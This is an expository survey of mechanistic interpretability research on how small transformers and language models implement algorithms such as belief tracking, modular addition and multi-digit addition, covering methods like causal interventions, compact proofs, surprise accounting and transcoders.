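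In the Mess3 family, a correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x for each step back, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other hidden states. If x is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so tokens one, two and three places back should get attention in the ratio 0.55 to 0.30 to 0.17. The trained networks' attention closely followed this predicted decay. If x is above ⅓, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head should fail to produce these corrections and two should be enough. The experiments confirmed this too.

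This is an algorithmic-level explanation of part of a trained transformer, and its risky predictions came true. It is incomplete because Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully describe how the next part of the network turns these approximate beliefs into nearly exact ones. They also studied only small transformers and one family of processes.

Separate beliefs can make the description more compact. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers can represent independent parts of a process separately, and *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two agents that respond to each other's actions. If each agent has three hidden states and the second has three possible actions, a joint belief takes up to 26 dimensions, but separate beliefs take 10. Trained transformers kept the beliefs in separate parts of their activations.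 Replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions roughly 98% of the way to the expected ones, though this did not work for every process. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any pair of interacting sequences can be described as two agents in feedback, so this description is informative only if it saves dimensions or passes tests like these.

Large language models seem to form belief states for processes that appear only in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear maps from the models' activations recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, but random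 beliefs did not have this effect. However, activations from sequences with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly high scores for most processes, and the effect on predictions could still come from only the part of the belief that determines the next-token prediction.

The models may not reach these beliefs by the ideal observer's method. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared several candidate algorithms with the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. The ideal belief was easy to read from the model's early layers, even where changing those layers' activations did not change the prediction as expected. The belief was also readable in OLMo-2-1B, but none of the interventions on that model had the expected effect. The practical algorithm whose internal quantities most strongly affected Qwen's predictions was one that learns from the prompt how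 to predict the next token from the last few. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the ideal observer using a limited window of recent tokens, even where a longer window would predict better.

Belief geometry is mainly an account of what a network represents. The update rule specifies which belief is correct after each token, but a network can arrive at nearly the same belief by recursion, by adding up corrections or by looking at a short window of tokens. These are different algorithms, and they should fail on different sequences. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) similarly argues that a theory of the ideal learner doesn't predict how a network will generalise to kinds of sequence it never saw in training. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) accordingly requires a proposed set of states to predict the transitions between them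 on new data and have the right causal effects.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody can calculate the correct belief states for it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for triangles and similar shapes in a language model's activations on such text. Only one cluster of features passed tests of both prediction and causal effect, and the result is preliminary.

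## How far small trained networks have been reduced to algorithms

Algorithms are easiest to look for in small networks with precisely defined tasks, because researchers can run the network on every input and already know the right answers. The task they have studied most is modular addition, which adds two numbers, a and b, and takes the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way with a modulus of 12. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 8 + 6 is 14, and dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

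### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The network had an attention layer followed by a layer of 512 hidden units, with more than 200,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

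Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles on a circle. Its method has three steps:

1. Convert a and b into the angles wa and wb, and represent each angle by its cosine and sine. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. Calculate the cosine and sine of the combined angle, w(a + b).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

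The last two steps use identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. Adding 8 and 6 gives a combined angle whose cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and whose sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. That angle is 60 degrees, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

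With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency puts the numbers around the circle in a different order, so a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and an answer one too large scores about −2.

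Any table of numbers can be written as a sum of enough waves, so finding waves in a network proves little. The evidence is that this network uses only a few of them and does worse without them. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six are prominent in the weights that represent the input numbers, and the later layers use five of those. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five from the network's output scores, its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose sharply. When they kept only the five, the loss fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units, each with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3%.

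A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores and has a lower loss than the network itself. Five frequencies and five coefficients can therefore replace the whole network for addition, and the part of the output they leave out slightly increases the loss.

Training favoured this method because weight decay penalised large weights. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies throughout training. They found that it first memorised the examples, then gradually built up the circular method, and finally lost the memorised solution, which used larger weights. Test accuracy jumped only in the last stage. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never generalised. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the same identities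 appear in a different kind of network, which generates an image of the answer.

### A second method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. They used a modulus of 59 and fixed the attention layer so that it always gave both inputs equal weight. The network still places numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

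On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees. Doubling this gives 420 degrees, or 60 after subtracting a full turn, which is again the position of 2. The halfway point for 1 and 1 is at 30 degrees, and doubling that also gives 60. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza, because halfway points with the same answer lie in the same pair of opposite slices. They call the earlier method the Clock.

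The Pizza has a weakness. The halfway point between 8 and 2 is the centre of the circle, and so is the halfway point between 9 and 3, although the answers are 10 and 0. The further apart the two inputs are on the circle, the closer the halfway point is to the centre and the weaker the score:

Clock score: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The two formulas make different predictions, which Zhong and colleagues tested. When they reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention got 100% with three circles, as the Clock formula predicts.

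They then trained many networks with settings between fixed and ordinary attention. Most networks with circular representations switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks switched later. Some networks may combine both methods.

But by a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of those with two to four layers had circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study. So even for modular addition, they found the two clean algorithms in only a minority of the trained networks.

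### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They base their account of this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

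The theorem requires a modulus that splits into factors, as 91 splits into 7 × 13, but a network can do something similar with a prime modulus such as 59 or 113. With a modulus of 66, a unit that computes a wave of frequency 11 gives the same value to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, neighbouring numbers in such a group get close but not identical values: 0, 6 and 12 get 1, 0.996 and 0.98. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. In their account, each unit responds when the answer lies in a particular group, and the network combines the groups from several frequencies until one answer stands out.

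They tested this on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In many settings, they could replace the hidden units with fitted waves and keep accuracy at 100%, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and in trained networks it grew at about that rate. With a modulus of 66, the networks learned frequencies that give exact groups more often than others.

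This unity comes partly from choosing a coarser description. Any two methods for the same task share some description, even if it is only "adds modulo n". The part about groups also follows directly from the waves. A wave is positive on one stretch of its circle, so a unit that computes a wave can respond only to numbers that are near each other on that circle.

Such different networks nearly always use a small number of waves. This description could have turned out false, since a network that had memorised a table of sums wouldn't fit it. It also covers more networks than the Clock or the Pizza alone, but it leaves out how the two inputs combine, which is where the methods differ. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it uses the Pizza, because only then does the distance between the inputs matter. In terms of causal abstraction, the shared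 algorithm is a higher-level description than the Clock or the Pizza, and all three can be true.

McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why a one-layer network without attention learns every available frequency if it receives each number as a separate input, but only a handful if it first learns its own representation of the numbers.

### Proofs as a test of compactness

The formula for modular addition is much shorter than the weights, but it mainly describes the hidden layer's inputs and outputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, which applies to a description of the computation itself. An explanation passes if it helps shorten a proof that the network is accurate.

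Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had a single attention head and no hidden layer after it, and averaged 99.92% accuracy. They work by giving larger numbers more attention and copying the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 60 gets around 41 times as much as 57.

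One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, which gives the exact figure but requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses what is known about the network to skip cases, and assumes the worst case for everything it doesn't check. It guarantees a minimum accuracy, which may be far below the true one.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
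|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking numbers three at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the weights that control attention and those that bypass it | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Further simplifications shortened the proof by much less and lowered the guarantee much more, to about 28%. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof, and the shorter ones generally used more knowledge of how the network works. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

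They traced much of the lost accuracy to what they call structureless noise. In the weights that control attention, one pattern, "more attention to larger numbers", is about 620 times stronger than the next, and the rest looks random. But those weights are a product of several matrices, and each matrix has a small remainder that the pattern doesn't explain. A proof that simplifies the matrices separately must assume that these remainders combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

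The same effect occurs when many small errors are added. If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically around 100, but in the worst case it is 10,000. To rule out the worst case, the proof has to show that the errors largely cancel out. The obvious way to do this is to multiply out the matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that the total error often stays small for no reason that can be stated briefly.

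This is an obstacle to compact proofs, but a weaker objection to algorithmic explanations. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" can correctly describe how these networks work even if nobody can briefly prove that the leftovers are harmless. Researchers can check whether they are harmless by removing them and running the network.

### How the hidden layer doubles an angle

In networks trained on modular addition, the hidden layer remained unexplained for almost two years. Nanda and colleagues had described its inputs and outputs, and Zhong and colleagues had shown, by trying every input, that it doubles the angle in the Pizza method, but neither group had explained how the layer does this. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that it approximates an integral, the area under a curve.

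Most hidden units respond to a wave of one frequency, shifted by some angle φ. Each unit also contributes a wave to the scores for the possible answers, and Yip and colleagues noticed that the shift of this second wave is almost exactly 2φ. The shifts of different units are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like adding up thin rectangles under a curve, and with infinitely many units the total would be

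∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The left side contains half of the combined angle, which is what the average of two points supplies, and the right side contains the whole angle. The small factor for the distance between the inputs, which is the same for every unit, is left out here.

Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 networks. They also used it to calculate an upper bound on the layer's error. The length of that calculation grows with the number of weights, whereas trying every input means repeating a calculation of that length for each one. The bound counted as informative if it was smaller than the integral itself, which is a low bar. Still, the explanation replaces hundreds of units with one formula, even though no unit in the layer has a recognisable function of its own.

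### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, supported the work on compact proofs but considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* recommends explanations based on the assumption that there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out. Mathematicians reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern.

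ARC measures such explanations by adding up two kinds of surprise, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, which is 1 bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times out of four on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always true. An explanation that checks this gate by gate takes 23 bits in total and leaves no surprise.

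The sum resembles a two-part code and likewise depends on starting assumptions. The OR gate would have taken more than 1 bit to specify if there had been more than two kinds of gate to choose from. ARC accepts a lookup table as an adequate explanation of a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total.

This standard also defines when the search for an explanation can end. Training selects one set of weights out of many, and the strength of that selection can be expressed in bits. ARC counts the network as fully understood if an explanation's total surprise is no higher than that number of bits.

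### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but has not fully understood it.

These networks read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has two hidden units and ten parameters. It handles lists of two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand. If the list is (3, 5), its first step stores 3 as the pair (3, 0), with one unit for positive numbers and the other for negative ones. The second step subtracts the stored number from the new one, which leaves (2, 0). The output weights turn this into a score of 2 for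 the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the first.

The trained version does nearly the same. It compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second, and the multiples depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions one multiple only has to be larger than the other, but in the other two they have to be equal, and training made them equal to about one part in 2,000. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection in training.

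Checking every region does not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found clear roles for five units. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. After 3, 1 and 5, for example, the first holds 3 and the second holds 2. The other three compare the latest number with a running maximum, and two of those maxima leave out one earlier number.

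Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that ARC could not separate into parts. ARC did design a network that extends the same idea by calculating the maximum of the list with each number left out in turn, and this network is 99% accurate. But it needs 22 units, so the trained network, which has only 16, cannot be doing the whole task this way. ARC also had no account of how the small errors in its description add up.

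Readers who took up the challenge have since described more of this network. In one account, its state moves in a spiral as it reads the list, the angle records a position, and a smaller correction depends on whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. Disabling almost any unit severely reduces accuracy. These descriptions are long and still incomplete.

To meet ARC's standard, a method must estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as running the network on random lists would with the same amount of computing. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's conjecture that such a method exists for anything that random sampling can estimate. ARC would regard finding one for the 432-parameter network as a major breakthrough, but it has not said that the network lacks an algorithm.

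### Extracting programs automatically

Most of these explanations took people a lot of work to find. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the search for such explanations in recurrent networks. Their method first trains the smallest network it can find that performs a task perfectly in tests. It then simplifies the weights without changing the outputs, groups the network's states into clusters, and tries to label the clusters with bits or whole numbers. Finally, it looks for short formulas that give the next label and the output, and writes them as a Python program.

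Michaud and colleagues' method extracted a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. In one network, which adds two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, representing the four combinations of two bits, the latest digit of the answer and the carry. The extracted program does ordinary column addition. It sets the new digit to 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the old carry are 1, and sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of the three are. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program is correct for binary numbers of any length, which no set of tests on the network could have shown.

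The method often failed on tasks similar to ones it solved. It found a program for keeping a running total with a modulus of 3, but not with any modulus from 4 to 8. It also found one for checking whether the last three bits contained an odd number of 1s, but not for the last four. Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries into the table of states, and the search for an exact formula then failed, even when a person could see the rule in the table. Other networks, such as those that find the most common number in a list, stored quantities that vary continuously, which the method couldn't label.

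Transformers have no single state that they update at each step, so researchers have instead used RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations match those a transformer can perform. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how programmers can compile RASP programs into transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) went in the opposite direction in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrote a trained transformer as an equivalent, very long RASP program, then used causal interventions to find a small part that was sufficient on its own.

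Small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and artificial languages could often be reduced to simple, readable programs, provided that they also worked on inputs longer than those in their training data. This condition makes sense because a network that fits only the lengths it has seen doesn't need a general rule. It also limits what the result shows about transformers that fail on longer inputs.

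Other researchers change the network to make extraction easier. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from an architecture called the Discrete Transformer. This shows that training can find programs when the architecture encourages it, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary networks. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies program search to individual attention heads in language models, and reports that programs can replace a substantial fraction of attention patterns without changing behaviour much. However, a program for one head doesn't explain how the whole network reaches its answer.

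### Why some tiny networks resist

A network with few weights can still be hard to explain. People understand the network that adds modulo 113 far better than the one that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, although the first has about 500 times as many weights.

How fully a network can be reduced to an algorithm depends partly on its task. In modular addition, raising one input by 1 and lowering the other by 1 never changes the answer, and waves fit this symmetry well. But an easy task isn't sufficient for a full reduction, since finding the second-largest number also takes only a few lines of code. Training matters too, since the addition network needed a penalty on large weights to generalise.

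Spare capacity may also help. Yip and colleagues' integral is a better approximation when the layer has more units, and McCracken and colleagues found that units fit a single wave more closely in wider networks. A network with 16 units for ten positions may have to use each unit for several purposes. However, Michaud and colleagues looked for the smallest networks that worked and could still read programs from about half of them. Those networks all performed their tasks perfectly, whereas the 432-parameter network is wrong almost 5% of the time. To be right on every one of a large set of inputs, a network probably has to follow something close to an exact rule, but a mixture of partial rules can be enough if it only has to be right most of the time. This explanation of the pattern is plausible but rests on only a few cases.

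Failure to find an algorithm is weak evidence that none exists. The hidden layer in modular addition seemed to have no simple description until Yip and colleagues found one, and some of Michaud and colleagues' failures were clearly due to their method. Standards for a successful explanation also differ. ARC asks for one that predicts how often the network makes mistakes, while the explanation of modular addition counts as a success even though it leaves 5% of the variance in the output scores unexplained. By that looser standard, part of the 432-parameter network already has an algorithmic-level explanation.

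The remaining 11 units could still be a case of Marr's Type 2 theory, with many interacting processes and no shorter account. Their dense connections are what one would expect in that case, but also if researchers were looking at the wrong variables. A rotation can hide a simple algorithm in a network with only two hidden units, and nobody has ruled out a more complicated version of the same problem here.

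## What has been found inside language models

Researchers have used addition to test whether a language model has an algorithm, because they can compare the model's method with column addition and other methods known to be correct. Nobody has a correct method to compare with for most of what a language model does, such as continuing a story. Researchers have proposed three different accounts of how language models add.

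### Thousands of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In these models, each number up to some limit is a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long. To find the parts that matter, the researchers used interchange interventions on pairs of problems and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and hidden layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. When the researchers kept only the important parts and set the rest to their average values, the correct answer kept 96% of its score.

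About 200 units in each of these later layers, or 1.5%, did most of the arithmetic. For each arithmetic operation, Nikankin and colleagues took the 3,200 most important units and plotted their activity against the two numbers in the problem. One unit is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. An automatic test matched 91% of the units to at least one such rule, or heuristic. The match could be loose, since the test required only about 60% overlap between the problems that activated a unit and those that fit its rule.

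The model combines many rules to reach an answer. On 226 − 68, each rule adds a little to the score of 158, and together they put it ahead of the alternatives. Disabling all the units for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that type covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

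### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and about Llama3.1-8B, which is closely related to a third. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

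"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that the activations for a number are close to a combination of nine quantities. One is the number itself, and the other eight are its cosine and sine with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, so the paper calls this a generalised helix.

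They propose that the models add by combining angles, as small networks do in modular addition. In 36 + 59, for example, 36 is at 216 degrees on the circle that repeats every 10, and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, they are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and the total of 342 is the position of 95. Neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the second circle but 36 degrees apart on the first, so a model with slightly noisy angles is more accurate if it uses both circles.

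To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for the first number with values calculated from the nine quantities. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. Using the real activations raised it by 8.34, and using only the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position, hidden layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

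The researchers could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices, which is the step that performs the addition. Their account therefore describes the inputs and outputs of this step better than the step itself.

### A rough total and an exact last digit

The third account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a substitute for the model out of features, units that are easier to interpret than the original ones. For 36 + 59, one group of features computes a total of roughly 92. Another group computes that the sum ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together, these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

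This method works without carrying a one. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the last digit determines the answer if the rough total is accurate enough. That would be consistent with earlier searches that used rotations and did not find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed some of a model's features while it added 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. So the account predicts some of the model's errors but not others.

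They also explain why a network would need so many narrow rules. A unit adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Let u(x) be the contribution of the first number and v(y) that of the second, with the unit's bias included in u. Then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is above zero, so at least one bracket on the right must also be above zero. The unit is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose totals are 4 and 6. No unit that combines the two numbers in this way can detect "the total is 5" in one step, so the network needs intermediate units for narrower combinations. In Haiku, the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" plays that role.

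Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the same feature at work in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because the journal's first volume appeared in 1960. When they replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction became 1998. This reuse suggests a general procedure for adding, since a table of memorised sums would not obviously produce it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described ordinary column addition with a carried one, which did not match the mechanism they had found.

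### How the three accounts fit together

The accounts are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. A unit that is active when the total is odd follows a wave that repeats every 2, and a unit for totals ending in 5 follows one that repeats every 10. Many of the narrow rules could therefore be waves with a cut-off. Ameisen and colleagues see their rough and exact features as low- and high-precision versions of the angle-based method. But they also found features that the four circles cannot describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

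*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports features for the last digit and the tens digit of the total among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so these features are not just products of Anthropic's substitute model. In modular addition, hundreds of neurons each contribute one shifted wave, and only their sum doubles an angle accurately. Something similar might happen in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J, though nobody has shown this yet. If it does, the rules would describe the individual neurons and the helix would describe their combined effect.

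*Arithmetic in the Wild: Llama uses Base-10 Addition to Reason About Cyclic Concepts* (2026) identifies just 28 units in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses for addition. When every other hidden unit in that layer is set to zero, accuracy on addition falls only from 95% to 86%. The units that matter for counting forward in months, weekdays and hours are all among these 28, except for one that matters for hours. So the model works out which month comes six months after August using the units it uses for ordinary addition, rather than a separate mechanism for 12-month cycles.

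*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to the phrase "the addition circuit" because it suggests one self-contained mechanism. The model runs several computations in parallel, and each one alone leaves the answer ambiguous. Other models may add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained only on addition can use several strategies when each number is one token, and that their representations vary with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

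### When a collection of rules is an algorithm

The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues contrast with algorithms together form an algorithm, though an unreliable one. Finding the rules that apply, adding up their votes and choosing the answer with the most votes is a definite procedure that works on representations of numbers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) takes much the same view. It defines a heuristic as a cue that helps to predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule, and it treats a weighted combination of heuristics as a high-level account in the sense of causal abstraction. Other accounts may also fit.

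Whether the collection is compact is harder to establish, but figures from Kantamneni and Tegmark allow a rough estimate. They selected 4,587 units, or 1% of those in GPT-J, and fitted the input of each with a formula containing 27 adjustable numbers. Together the formulas contain about 124,000 numbers, and they replace the 18.8 million weights that compute these units' inputs. With the formulas substituted, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the units' real values. By this estimate, a description about 150 times shorter than the weights it replaces accounts for roughly three quarters of what the units do.

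But a table of the answers to all 10,000 sums needs only 10,000 numbers. The formulas are a wasteful way to describe the model's behaviour on small sums, and are useful only because they describe what happens inside the model. They also don't describe what the same units do in ordinary text.

A set of rules stops being compact when it has to grow with the number of cases. Rules about ranges have to multiply because larger totals need new ranges, but a rule about last digits, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", covers one in a hundred pairs of numbers however large the numbers are.

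The board game Othello shows that a long list of rules may also have a much shorter description. A player may place a disc on an empty square if a straight line from it passes over one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own. On a board of 64 squares, four of them occupied from the start, there are 960 such lines. A network with one unit for each line could identify legal moves without error and would look like a bag of 960 heuristics, even though the game's one-sentence rule generates all of them.

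OthelloGPT is a network that learned from lists of Othello moves to predict legal ones. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2022 that its activations encode the state of the board, and that altering this encoding changes the moves it predicts. A later analysis found that it relies on many heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues remark that heuristics could be enough for a finite board, but that no heuristic is likely to cover all of arithmetic. So before concluding that a network has only a collection of heuristics, an investigator should check whether a shorter rule generates them. For addition, the circles are the best candidate so far for such a rule.

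### Rewriting a model in simpler parts

Some researchers want to describe everything a model does at the algorithmic level, beyond small skills such as addition. Their main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

Suppose two units represent three concepts. We can give each concept a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them. To read a concept, the next layer measures how far the activations point in its direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first concept is present, with a strength of 1, the three measurements are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present together with the same strength, each reads ½ instead of 1. This scheme, called superposition, works well when few concepts are present at once, but neither unit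 represents a single concept.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations into the strengths of a very large number of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions. Its training penalises both errors in rebuilding and the use of many features at once. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a hidden layer's output from its input, so it can replace the computation as well as describe its result. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later hidden layers:

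| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active on an average token | 88 | 235 |
| Error in rebuilding the hidden layers' outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

With its hidden layers replaced, the 18-layer model had the same top prediction for the next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These excluded the easiest cases, where the original model gave the right answer a probability above 80%.

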